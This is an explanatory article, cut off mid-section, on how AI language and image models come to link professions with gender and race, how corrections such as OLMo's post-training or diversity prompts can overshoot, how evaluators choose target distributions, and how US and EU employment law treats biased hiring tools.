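# Race, gender and profession in AI systems: how stereotyped associations form, and why correcting one bias can create another

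## How AI models learn to link race and gender with professions

AI systems that write text, draw pictures or screen job applicants link professions with particular genders and races. A language model continuing a sentence about a nurse tends to write "she", and an image generator given only the word "engineer" draws mostly men. An association is a statistical link between a profession and a demographic group. Gender, race and age are attributes, or characteristics used to sort people into groups. Associations come from training, the process that sets a model's internal numbers from examples, and programmers do not write them in. Most of the examples come from the web.

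Some associations between gender and profession are accurate. About nine in ten American nurses are women, and a model that had not learned this would describe American hospitals poorly. But the same association can bias a model when it illustrates a careers leaflet, writes a reference letter, or ranks two otherwise identical CVs. Developers have therefore tried to weaken these links, and some attempts have overcorrected, creating bias in the opposite direction.

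### What a model learns to predict

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every next token, which may be only part of a word). In pre-training, the model does this throughout a huge collection of general text. At each point, the training software compares the model's probabilities with the word that actually follows, then slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make that word more likely next time. To write, the system picks a word according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

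Pre-training produces a base model, which does little but continue text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually in three stages. Fine-tuning continues the same prediction training on examples of good responses to requests. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, with the better one marked, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Any of these stages can change the model's associations. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) examines this stage by stage in a model named OLMo 3.

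Text-to-image models learn from captioned pictures. In diffusion, the common design, the training software adds random noise to a picture, and the model learns to estimate that noise with help from the caption. To generate an image, the system starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise step by step, guided by the user's prompt. A prompt such as "a photo of the face of an engineer" doesn't specify a gender, but the face must have some appearance, so the model uses features that appeared with similar captions in training.

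### From "the nurse … she" to a skewed probability

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 88 of every 100 pronouns that refer to a nurse in the training text are "she" and 12 are "he". If the model gives "she" the probability *p*, its average penalty is −0.88 ln *p* − 0.12 ln(1 − *p*), which is smallest at *p* = 0.88. Training therefore pulls the model towards the frequency in the text. The same procedure teaches it to put a comma after "however", and does not distinguish between grammar, fact and stereotype.

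Chen, C R and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs*, measured the probabilities that ten open models gave to male, female and other continuations of a prompt ("they" counted as other). They put each of the twenty most male and twenty most female occupations in US labour statistics into fifty prompts. In the male-dominated jobs, the male share ran from 84.4% to 100% when the prompt asked directly for the person's gender, and from 73% to 94% when the model only had to supply a pronoun. The female share in the female-dominated jobs was lower, from 54.1% to 85.7% on the direct question. The gap is much smaller in the actual workforce, where men hold 94.4% of the male-dominated jobs and women hold 89.2% of the female-dominated ones. A likely reason for the models' skew towards men is that web text mentions men more often in almost every line of work.

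Counting the words next to a profession's name can link the profession to the wrong gender. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", and "female quarterback" than "male quarterback". Writers specify gender when it is unexpected, so a naive count would make nursing seem a more masculine job than quarterback. Models mostly avoid this mistake because they draw on all the words that appear around a profession's name, including words that themselves tend to occur near women or near men.

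### Words as lists of numbers, and the gender direction

A model converts each word into a vector, a list of numbers it can calculate with. Early systems gave each word one fixed list. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied word2vec, which had turned three million words and phrases from Google News articles into lists of 300 numbers each. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists, and the differences between lists also reflect meaning. For example, the difference between "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between "king" and "queen". The same arithmetic completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

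From this regularity they built a gender direction, a line in the number space along which gender varies:

1. Take pairs of words that differ mainly in gender. They used ten, among them she/he, woman/man, daughter/son and Mary/John.
2. Subtract one list from the other in each pair. If gender were the only difference, all ten results would be identical. They are not, partly because words have other uses (one can "man" a station).
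3. Find the single line that accounts for as much as possible of the variation among the ten differences, a standard calculation known as principal component analysis. One line accounted for most of it, far more than ten random lists would produce.
4. Project any other word onto that line. Multiplying its numbers by the line's numbers, pair by pair, and adding up gives the word's position between the "he" end and the "she" end.

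Homemaker, nurse, receptionist and librarian lay furthest towards "she", while maestro, skipper, protege and philosopher lay furthest towards "he". Across 327 occupations, the average distance from neutral was 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is modest, since two random lists of 300 numbers would average about 0.05, but the order of the occupations was far from random. Their order correlated at 0.51 with the number of US crowd workers who rated each job as stereotyped, and at 0.81 with the order in a different set of vectors made from different text. Gender also affected the similarity between words with no gender in their meaning. "Receptionist" lay nearer to "softball" than to "football", and the researchers attributed about two thirds of its similarity to "softball" to the gender direction. To correct the bias, they removed that direction from the vectors, a forerunner of many later corrections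 inside models.

In the same year Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, compared such vectors with the world outside the text. (*Science* published a version in 2017.) Their vectors came from 840 billion tokens of web text. For an occupation word *w*, a set *A* of female words (she, woman, sister and so on) and a set *B* of male ones, they computed

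*s*(*w*) = [average similarity of *w* to *A* − average similarity of *w* to *B*] ÷ standard deviation of *w*'s similarities to all the words in *A* and *B*.

Across fifty occupations, this score correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women who held the job in US statistics for 2015. The vectors came only from text, so the make-up of the workforce could be estimated from how people write. The paper concluded that a system cannot learn the meanings of words from ordinary language without also learning such regularities, and that designers would have to compensate for them. The same tests also found links that are not facts about employment, with female names nearer to family words and male names nearer to career words.

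In current language models, the list of numbers for a word such as "Jody" is no longer fixed but changes with the sentence around it. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) still found a gender direction in four open models. The study took nine of the ten original pairs (leaving out Mary/John), averaged each word's numbers over 6,000 sentences, and repeated the calculation. The top line accounted for 32% to 42% of the variation, compared with 18% for random word pairs in one of the models. It was least distinct in Mistral-7B.

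### What a first name carries

An and colleagues used the gender direction to study names, because applications, biographies and emails rarely state a person's gender or race but nearly always include a name. They placed 470 first names on the direction and compared their positions with US Social Security records. In one model, a name's position correlated at 0.65 with the percentage of women among people with that name. The probability that the model would answer "female" when asked about the name correlated with that percentage at 0.87. Mentioning a profession also shifts a name's position. Jody moves towards the female end after the sentence "Jody is a nurse" and towards the male end after "Jody is a comedian".

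A person's first name also influences which occupation a model assigns them. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* gave models real biographies, changed only the first name, and asked for the person's occupation. A model more often failed to recognise pastors when they had strongly feminine names, and dietitians when they had masculine names. A name's position on the gender direction only partly explained these errors, so it is not a reliable sign of biased behaviour. *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) used an unfinished sentence about what a new graduate wants to become as its prompt. Female names led to caregiving, assisting and teaching roles, and male names to athletic, executive and other professional ones. Some individual jobs were more evenly split, with "doctor" leaning 59.3% towards male names and "lawyer" 60.2% towards female names.

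AI models can also pick up a racial signal from a first name, even if the word "Black" or "White" never appears beside it. In a well-known field experiment, economists sent out nearly 5,000 résumés, identical except for the name, and found that candidates with typically White names were 50% more likely to get an interview offer. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues then looked at the first names from that experiment in word vectors. The White names were closer to words such as "joy" and "love", and the Black names were closer to words such as "agony" and "awful". This is indirect evidence about hiring, since the study measured how pleasant the names' associations were and no system selected candidates.

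### Why one cannot read race and gender separately

A name such as Lakisha or Brad signals both race and gender, as does a face. Counting each attribute separately can hide imbalances in how they combine. Suppose an image generator draws 100 surgeons, 50 of them White men and 50 Black women. Half are women and half are Black, so both counts look balanced, but the set contains no Black men or White women.

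Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, looked for such effects in GPT-2, an early and by present standards very small language model that was then the most downloaded text generator on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They collected 396,000 completions of sentences like "The Black woman works as a …", varying gender together with ethnicity, religion, sexuality or political affiliation, and added a set that used first names from five world regions. For each common job they then fitted an equation of the form

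log-odds of the job = *β*₀ + *β*₁ · woman + *γ* · group + *δ* · (woman × group).

*δ* would be zero if the effects of "woman" and of "Black" simply added up on this scale. In the ethnicity equations, *δ* differed detectably from zero in 38% of jobs for Hispanic women, 36% for Black women, 29% for Asian women and 16% for White women. "Maid" made up 6% of the jobs for "the woman" and 11% for "the Asian woman". "Prostitute" was among the five most common completions only for Black women.

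However, most of the gain in the equations' explanatory power came from gender alone, which added 3.3 percentage points on average. The combination terms added another 0.4. Explicit words had more effect than names, and completions for names from different continents stayed close to those for plain "man" and "woman". The authors found this reassuring for CV screening, where a name is often the only cue, but that conclusion is hard to extend to current models, which readily infer gender from names.

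### When the output is more skewed than the source

A model amplifies a bias when its output is more skewed than its training data, or than the workforce it is compared with. This can happen even if the model has learned nothing false. Suppose 70% of a profession's mentions are male and the model has learned that proportion exactly. If the system samples, drawing each word in proportion to its probability, 70% of its stories will have a man in the role. If it always takes the most likely word, 100% will, because "he" is always more likely. A temperature setting between 0 and 1 gives a result between these two. It raises each probability to the power 1/*T* before drawing, so at *T* = 0.7 the 70% becomes about 77%.

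Whether a model amplifies gender segregation can depend on the measure. Kirk and colleagues found that, within individual jobs, GPT-2 was less segregated than the American workforce. It put women into heavily male jobs 8.7 percentage points more often than real employers do, and into heavily female jobs 6.5 points less often. But it also concentrated women in fewer occupations. Eight occupations made up half of all completions for women, compared with sixteen for men. The five most common made up 41% of women's completions, while the five largest real occupations employ 17% of working women.

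Comparing a model's output with its training data can mislead in another way when the data are images. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) showed this in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, which studied the image generator Stable Diffusion and its public training set, LAION. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 images from each of four prompts. They then used a classifier to sort the faces by apparent gender, both in these images and in training pictures whose captions mention the job. If *G* is the percentage of women in the generated images and *T* is the percentage in the training pictures, amplification is |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|. Engineers were 25% female in the training pictures and 10% female in the output, so amplification was 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points. The average over all occupations was 12.57 points.

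Much of that average arose because captions state gender more often when it is unexpected, as in "male nurse". Captions gave the gender in 68% of the pictures of female mechanics, against 30% for male mechanics. A prompt containing only the word "engineer" resembles the captions that don't mention gender, and women were 10% of the engineers in pictures with those captions, exactly their share in the generated images. Comparing the generated images only with training pictures whose captions gave no gender reduced average amplification to 8.66 points. Further limiting the comparison to captions worded most like the prompts reduced it to 4.35.

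On this account, a person who types only a job title still gets one woman in ten engineers, but mostly because the model has learned what a caption implies when it doesn't mention gender. The researchers excluded any occupation whose skew switched from one gender to the other between the training data and the output, so their average cannot show whether a model has gone from too few women to too many.

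### From the Dolma corpus to the OLMo models

Researchers need a model's training text to trace an association from that text to the model's output. Most developers do not publish theirs, but OLMo's developers released the models together with their training corpus, Dolma, which contains about three trillion tokens. In *How far can bias go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) used Dolma to trace associations with 220 occupations through three versions of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a version with further training on preferences.

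To measure gender associations in the data, the researchers retrieved a sample of 100,000 documents per occupation and checked which gendered words appeared in the same sentence as the job title. Only 28 of the 220 occupations leaned female, with homemaker the most female at 84.8%. To measure associations in the output, they wrote 23 prompts, some neutral and some about highly capable or negligent workers, and collected 50 responses for every combination of occupation, prompt and sampling setting. They counted a text as female if it contained only female words such as "she" or "sister", counted it as male if it contained only male ones, and discarded the rest.

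| | Average distance from a 50–50 split | Average change in women's share against Dolma | Change in life and social science | Change in construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma text | 25 points | | | |
| Base model | 35 points | −8.52 | −5.38 | −7.29 |
| After example answers | 21 points | +10.53 | +31.62 | +4.90 |
| After preferences | 25 points | +27.12 | +51.78 | +9.95 |

The base model ranked professions by their share of women much as its training text did, but made women even scarcer. Post-training reversed the imbalance. After training on preferences, women were the majority in most occupations, and the model was, on average, as far from an even split as the raw text.

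Women's overall share across professions rose steeply, but the gain was very uneven. In the ranking of professions from most to least linked with women, science and engineering moved a long way towards the female end, while care and cleaning stayed near that end and construction and repair work stayed at the male end. Sampling settings and prompt wording together explained under 3% of the variation in each model. This small effect fits the arithmetic above, because none of the settings forced the model to choose the most likely word every time.

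Some of the reversal may come from the method. The base model received unfinished sentences, while the other two received requests such as describing a good candidate for a job, so the prompts changed along with the training. But it is hard to attribute a shift of 27 points to wording alone, because changing the wording within each model had so little effect. The shares also cover only texts with words of a single gender, which leaves out every description that avoided gender. Thaler and colleagues did not analyse the post-training data, so their figures show between which versions the reversal occurred but not which examples caused it.

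Models can now err in either direction, showing too few women in a profession at one stage of training and too many at the next, while their ranking of professions by share of women still partly follows the old stereotype. Anyone who wants to correct an association has to work out how to reduce it without overshooting, and how to distinguish a model that has lost a stereotype from one that has only changed the overall share of each group.

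## Choosing what a corrected output should look like

To judge whether a correction has gone too far, an evaluator needs a target distribution, which is the share of each group that a corrected output should show. The evaluator has to choose this target because no measurement supplies it, and much of the argument over whether a model is biased is about that choice.

Women were 87.3% of the 3.5 million registered nurses working in the United States in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*. Suppose three models each depict 100 nurses. The first depicts 100 women, the second 87 women and 13 men, and the third 50 of each.

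| Target | 100 women | 87 women, 13 men | 50 women, 50 men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares (50% women) | 50 points too many women | 37 points too many | On target |
| Workforce share (87.3% women) | 13 points too many women | On target | 37 points too few |
| Stated context: US Army nurses in 1944 (100% women) | On target | 13 points too few | 50 points too few |
| Identical treatment: a shortlist of 100 from 873 women and 127 men, all equally qualified | Men have no chance | Equal chances | A man is seven times as likely to be picked |

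Each model is right by at least one standard and badly wrong by another.

### The case for and against each target

Equal shares make most sense when the prompt gives no indication of gender or race. Someone who types "a nurse" hasn't asked for a woman, and an even split avoids repeating the effects of past barriers to entering certain jobs. The rule is also easy to state and applies to every profession alike. But it misrepresents American hospitals by making men look four times as common among nurses as they are. For race, the target also depends on how many groups are counted. FairFace, a widely used program for labelling faces, has seven racial categories, so equal shares would mean about 14% each. Merging them into four would raise the target to 25%.

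Workforce shares are facts, but an evaluator still has to decide whose workforce to use, and which job. "Nurse" could mean a registered nurse, a licensed practical nurse or, loosely, a nursing assistant. Women make up between 86.9% and 89.9% of all three, so the choice hardly affects the target for gender. But the Black share rises from 16.0% of registered nurses to 28.6% of licensed practical and vocational nurses and 39.3% of nursing assistants. Some jobs have no published shares, because the Bureau withholds percentages for occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (Kamali, Nasiri and Kamali, 2026) compared Midjourney's pictures with these statistics and found no share for models or florists. The same rule applies to physicists and mathematicians. A more basic objection is that the workforce reflects past exclusion, so a model that matches it exactly will keep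 presenting the effects of that exclusion as normal.

Identical treatment ignores group shares and requires that the model would make the same decision about a person if their gender or race were different. This suits hiring, where there are real people to be fair to, and an evaluator can test it by changing only the name on an application. The shortlist in the table has 87 women only because the imagined applicants mirror the workforce. If half of them had been men, the 50–50 shortlist would have been the fair one. The principle can't be applied when a generator is asked for "a nurse", because there is no individual to treat identically.

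Fidelity to a stated context gives the clearest right answers. The US Army Nurse Corps did not admit men until 1955, so a picture of its nurses in 1944 should show women, regardless of one's views on equal shares. But this standard requires a model that knows the relevant facts, and it doesn't help with the very large number of prompts that name a job and give no other context.

These targets can coexist in one system if the developer matches them to the request. An answer about who works in nursing should reflect workforce figures, a ranking of applicants should treat them identically whatever their race or gender, and a historical scene should follow the historical record. For the bare prompt "a nurse", the choice of target depends on values. The developer can leave that choice to the user, as Google Translate does when it offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for a Turkish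 sentence that doesn't mark gender.

### Overcorrection, spillover and residual association

Once there is a target, a correction can fail in several ways. One is overcorrection, which moves the same attribute past the target, so that the other group is now favoured or over-represented. If *s*₀ and *s*₁ are the shares of women before and after the correction and *t* is the target, the correction has overshot when *s*₀ − *t* and *s*₁ − *t* have opposite signs. Suppose a developer changes the share of women among a model's nurses from 100% to 50%. This exactly meets a target of equal shares. If the target is instead the workforce share of 87.3%, the error goes from +12.7 to −37.3 percentage points, so the model has been overcorrected and is further from the target than before.

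The formula needs to allow for chance. A model whose true share was 87.3% would produce between about 81 and 94 women in most batches of 100 images, so finding 84 is not evidence of overshooting. An evaluator who wants to detect an error of two or three points needs over a thousand images.

Spillover is a change in one attribute's bias caused by a correction aimed at another attribute. Suppose an image generator draws 100 nurses, all women, 16 of them Black. After an instruction to include men, it draws 50 women, 8 of them Black, and 50 men, all White. The correction has balanced gender but halved the share of Black nurses. Whether spillover is harmful depends on the target for the second attribute. If the generator had started with 30 Black nurses, a fall to 16 would have matched the Black share of the registered-nurse workforce. Some spillover scores change sign when the evaluator switches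 targets.

A residual association is a stereotype that still affects a model's behaviour after the visible imbalance has gone. A story generator might write equal numbers of male and female nurses but have the men run the ward and the women comfort the patients. The stereotype can also persist in the ranking of professions by women's share. A correction that adds 30 percentage points to that share in every job leaves the ranking unchanged. A model can show both overcorrection and a residual association, as OLMo did after preference training if the target is equal shares.

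### When a model ought to distinguish between groups

Most bias tests assume that a fair model responds the same way whichever group a question mentions. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 bias tests for language models and found that a model could score perfectly on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. They argue that ignoring these differences is often the wrong aim. For example, American law lets a synagogue restrict its search for an executive director to Jews, so a model that says this is illegal is mistaken.

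Bias tests can be divided into three kinds by what their answers depend on. Descriptive tests have factual answers, such as which groups are over-represented in an occupation. Normative tests have answers that depend on values, which the tester has to state. Correlation tests, such as completing "The woman worked as …", don't specify whether the output should match the world as it is or as it should be. More than half of the existing tests were correlation tests, which also produce most of the evidence on professions and gender.

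Wang and colleagues then wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions, four descriptive and four normative. In each set, 1,000 questions call for distinguishing between groups and 1,000 call for treating them alike. If a model correctly picks out the group in *A* of the first thousand, and wrongly picks a group in *F* of the second thousand, its scores are

difference awareness = *A* ÷ 1,000

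contextual awareness = *A* ÷ (*A* + *F*).

The first score falls when a model misses real differences, and the second falls when it makes distinctions where it shouldn't. A model that guesses scores one third on both.

The researchers tested ten models from 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored between 0.95 and 1 on two popular bias tests, but seldom above 0.75 on either of the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. When the researchers tried four standard instructions to be unbiased on three of the larger models, difference awareness got worse in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation would answer that neither gender was after being told to be fair. An instruction to stress group differences improved difference awareness, but it also made models report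 differences where there were none.

The factual questions are persuasive because nobody benefits from a model that gets employment statistics wrong. The normative ones are harder to accept as a general standard. In one set, the model is asked whether more should be done to increase the representation of, say, Black management analysts, and "no additional effort" is marked wrong if the group is under-represented. An opponent of affirmative action would mark that answer right. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and advise users to pick the sets whose values they share and not to average across them. The questions are also multiple-choice and mostly American, so a good score does not guarantee good behaviour when a model writes a reference letter.

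### The factual cost of asking for diversity

The same difficulty arises when image generators depict history. Google's Gemini became notorious for drawing racially diverse Nazi soldiers. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures how much instructions to diversify images reduce historical accuracy. Its 756 cases each pair a historical event with a type of participant. GPT-4o used Wikipedia passages to label which races or genders took part, and two people who checked 130 of the labels found about 93% correct.

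The researchers asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 for pictures of each group, first without a diversity instruction and then with one of two. One instruction asked for people "from diverse gender / racial groups". The other added that anyone could hold the role regardless of gender or skin colour. FairFace labelled the faces. The main score for each picture is the percentage of possible demographic groups that the generator handled correctly, by including those who were actually present and leaving out those who were not.

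| DALL-E 3 | Plain prompt | With a diversity instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Racial groups handled correctly | 64.9% | 56.4% to 56.6% |
| Genders handled correctly | 78.4% | 69.7% to 71.7% |
| Surplus racial groups per picture | 1.3 | 2.0 to 2.2 |

Stable Diffusion's accuracy on race fell less, from 63.7% to between 58.6% and 60.8%. The paper's most quoted number is a 182% rise in divergence from the true level of diversity, but this averages a 57% rise for race and a 307% rise for gender, where the original error was small. The accuracy figures give a better sense of how much worse the outputs became.

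Even with plain prompts, DALL-E 3's pictures contained more racial groups than were historically present. Some of that surplus probably comes from errors by the FairFace classifier, since one mislabelled face in a crowd can add a group. But the same classifier was used for every prompt, so its errors do not easily explain why the surplus grew when the prompts changed.

This loss of accuracy can be avoided while still prompting for diversity. Wan and colleagues had a language model look up who took part in the event and add those facts to the prompt alongside the diversity instruction. Accuracy on racial groups rose to between 68.6% and 69.5%, higher than with the plain prompt. The added facts allow the target to change with the context, whereas a fixed instruction pushes every picture towards the same one.

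### Do stereotyped pictures change the viewer?

One argument for equal shares, or for going beyond them, is that pictures shape what people believe about who can do a job. Sim, Brigham and colleagues tested this in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias* (2025), which reports three studies with 1,881 American participants who thought they were evaluating a new image generator. Participants chose prompts for twelve occupations, six stereotypically male and six stereotypically female, and saw four pictures for each. All the pictures came from Stable Diffusion XL, but the researchers controlled the mix so that four, three, two or none fitted the stereotype, depending on the condition. A comparison group saw only pictures of objects such as books and phones.

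Everyone then took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words. People who sort faster when words for men share a key with words like "genius" get a positive score, which is taken as a sign that they automatically link men with brilliance.

Stereotyped pictures did not strengthen that link. In the first study, the comparison group averaged 0.20, people who saw only stereotyped pictures 0.18, and people who saw balanced ones 0.22, and these differences were well within chance. Only pictures that reversed every stereotype had an effect, lowering the score to 0.10. The effect was smaller in the second study, where people who saw reversed pictures scored 0.11. People who saw only objects scored 0.15, a difference that could be due to chance, and people who saw no pictures scored 0.18, a difference that was barely statistically significant. In the third study the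 effect disappeared, with scores of 0.17 after reversed pictures and 0.14 after objects. Across the three studies, scores averaged about 0.04 lower after reversed pictures than after objects, with a margin of error just as large.

The title therefore overstates the results. The researchers suggest that news fatigue in February 2025 may have weakened the effect in the third study, but it is at least as likely that the effect was never reliable. These results don't show that stereotyped pictures are harmless, because participants saw 48 pictures of workers in one sitting, not thousands over years, and already held the stereotype. Sim and colleagues also point to earlier experiments in which stereotyped image-search results made people favour men in hiring decisions. But a developer can't cite this paper as evidence that balanced pictures reduce viewers' bias.

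When asked which policy they preferred, 44% of participants in the third study chose accurate workforce shares, 32.4% chose equal shares, and 18.3% said it didn't matter. Only 4% wanted pictures that reverse the stereotype, the one kind that had shown any effect, and 1.3% wanted exaggerated gaps. Women who had just seen balanced or reversed pictures mostly chose equal shares, while most men chose accuracy regardless of which pictures they had seen. Users' preferences therefore don't provide a neutral way to choose the target either.

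### What US employment law counts as a failure

For hiring, US law already settles part of this choice. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to treat applicants differently because of race or sex (disparate treatment). It also forbids disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral screens out one group more than another and the employer cannot show that the job requires it. In June 2025 the Supreme Court confirmed that members of majority groups need no extra evidence to bring a claim. A screener that used to favour men and now favours women therefore still fails the legal standard. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) take the same position in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, an audit of fourteen language models.

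The law also limits how a bias can be corrected. Since 1991, Title VII has banned adjusting employment test scores or using different pass marks by race or sex. A vendor that found its software under-rated male nurses could remove whatever caused the error, but adding points to every man's score would risk a lawsuit.

*Mobley v. Workday* is important because it involves disparate impact. Workday sells software that employers use to screen applicants, and Derek Mobley and other rejected applicants allege that it disadvantaged people by race, sex, age and disability. The court had earlier accepted that Workday could plausibly count as an "agent" of the employers (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin mostly refused to dismiss the latest version of the complaint. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal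 Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* reports that she held that California's discrimination law could apply to tools run from the company's headquarters there, and that Workday could be directly liable for its own part in the screening. She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiff had not asked permission to add it.

The ruling decides which claims can go forward, not whether the software discriminated. Workday disputes the whole case. In its November filings, it said that it made none of the hiring decisions and asked the judge to stop applicants from suing as a group (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim alone. A hearing is due on March 9, 2027 (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026).

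One of the surviving claims alleges that hiring tools can detect signs of illness, such as medical leave, and reject people because of them. Such a tool could give the same answer to two CVs that differ only in the name and still screen out a protected group, so identical treatment may not be enough. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but private plaintiffs can still bring them.

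### Audit rules in New York and the European Union

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools within the year before their use. The central figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group.

In the nurse shortlist with 50 men and 50 women, the tool picked 39.4% of the men and 5.7% of the women, so the ratio for women is 0.15. The ratio for women rises to 0.97 with 87 women and 13 men, and the ratio for men is zero when all 100 are women. Because each group's selection rate is divided by the highest group's rate, the ratio can show a bias in either direction, including one that a correction created. Auditors must also report it for combinations such as Black women, which can reveal some spillover. Since the ratio compares real applicants, who may differ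 in their qualifications, a low ratio is a reason to investigate, not proof of unequal treatment.

The city's Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Federal guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio under four fifths as a sign of adverse impact, but an employer can publish a ratio of 0.15 and still comply with the city law. Employers break the law if they use the tool without an audit, without publishing a summary of the results or without notifying candidates. Mills gives the penalty as up to $1,500 per violation per day, and mentions a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller that criticised the law's enforcement. In Connecticut, employers have not been able to use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim since October 2026.

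The EU's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk. Their developers will have to check training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, manage the risks, arrange human oversight and show that the systems meet the Act's requirements before selling them. Like the New York law, the Act requires a process but doesn't set a share for women or any other group. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, delayed these duties until December 2, 2027 for recruitment and similar uses, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Existing European bans on employment discrimination apply in the meantime.

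### The US order on ideological neutrality

None of these employment rules covers a generated picture of a nurse. The closest thing to an official American standard for generated content is the July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which applies to language models that federal agencies buy. Its "truth-seeking" principle says models should answer factual questions truthfully and put historical accuracy first. Its "ideological neutrality" principle says developers should not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into the output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as one such ideology and cites, as a warning, a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings.

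By that standard, an image of male army nurses in 1944 is a failure. A hidden diversity instruction that produced the image is also a failure, but it would not be if the user had typed it. The order is much less clear about the prompt "a nurse" with no further detail. A model's statement that half of American nurses are men would be false, but a picture of one male nurse isn't a claim about the workforce, and the order doesn't specify how often a model should show nurses as men.

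## Measuring the link in generated text

Whichever target evaluators choose, they must then find out what the model writes. Two tests of the same model can give opposite results, partly because some tests detect the ranking of professions and others the level.

### Pronouns, candidates and probabilities

In an ambiguous-pronoun test, the tester gives the model a sentence such as "The engineer met the secretary after she had finished lunch" and asks who had finished lunch. Grammar allows either answer, so a model that answers "the secretary" for "she" and "the engineer" for "he" is relying on gender. But the test only compares two jobs, so it shows which one the model links more strongly with women, not how often the model makes each one a woman. A model that makes 80% of its engineers and 98% of its secretaries women would still tend to match "she" with the secretary, just like a model whose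 engineers are nearly all men. Such sentences are also easy to recognise as bias tests, and a model may have learned to be careful only with them.

In a forced choice, the model has to pick between two people. *Hire Me or Not?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used pairs of names, such as Andrew and Shirley, with 62 occupations and gave no facts about either person's abilities. The model first answered whether each person had various skills, then whether each was qualified for the job, and finally which of the two was more qualified. The score is how often the model picked the woman after calling both people unqualified, minus how often it picked the man, so a positive score means an unexplained preference for women.

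The models differed in which gender they favoured. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured women as politicians (0.84), senators (0.82) and doctors (0.32), but men as mechanics (−0.62) and pilots (−0.66). GPT-4o-mini, a newer model, favoured women in every job where its score was at least 0.2 from zero, including dentist (0.50), surgeon (0.32) and pilot (0.20). Llama 2 70B's scores stayed close to zero, between −0.13 and 0.085.

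These preferences depend on which answers are available. When GPT-3.5-turbo could choose the man, the woman or "unknown", it almost never chose "unknown". In a follow-up question that also allowed "both" and "neither", it answered "neither" 82% of the time. But the follow-up asked who "was" a pilot rather than who was more qualified, so the extra options may not fully explain the change. The published prompt lists the woman's skills before the man's. A tendency to pick the first candidate could account for part of GPT-4o-mini's consistent preference for women, but it can't explain why GPT-3.5-turbo preferred female senators and male pilots.

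With an open model, the tester can read the probability of each next word directly, without sampling any text, as Chen and colleagues did with OccuGender, the test in *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs*. After a prompt such as "I have a friend who is a firefighter", they add up the probabilities of all continuations that indicate a woman (*P*<sub>f</sub>), a man (*P*<sub>m</sub>) or neither (*P*<sub>d</sub>), and calculate

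share of women = *P*<sub>f</sub> ÷ (*P*<sub>m</sub> + *P*<sub>f</sub> + *P*<sub>d</sub>).

They pair every job with every prompt because the wording also affects which gender a model chooses. Models were more likely to make the friend male when the friend actively did something, such as giving suggestions. A tester who used that wording only for engineers would mistake its effect for a stereotype about engineering.

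Instruction tuning (fine-tuning a model to follow requests) often strengthened the ordinary stereotypes that OccuGender found. On direct questions about female-dominated jobs, Llama 3 8B gave women 54.4% of the probability before instruction tuning and 85.3% after. For male-dominated jobs, no instruction-tuned model gave women more than 11.8% on average. All forty jobs are heavily dominated by one gender, so the test can't show how models treat more evenly mixed jobs. A model's choice of a single pronoun may also be a poor predictor of stereotyping in a whole story.

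### Ten models and 79,500 stories

Storytelling is closer to how people use these models, and it makes the purpose of the test less obvious. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), Chen, Zhan and colleagues, a different team from OccuGender's, asked ten models for the opening and setting of a story, including the full name of a main character with a given occupation. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.2 3B, three sizes of Gemma 2 and four versions of Gemini. Each model wrote 75 stories per occupation for 106 occupations, with a new session for every story. The stories averaged nearly 1,400 words.

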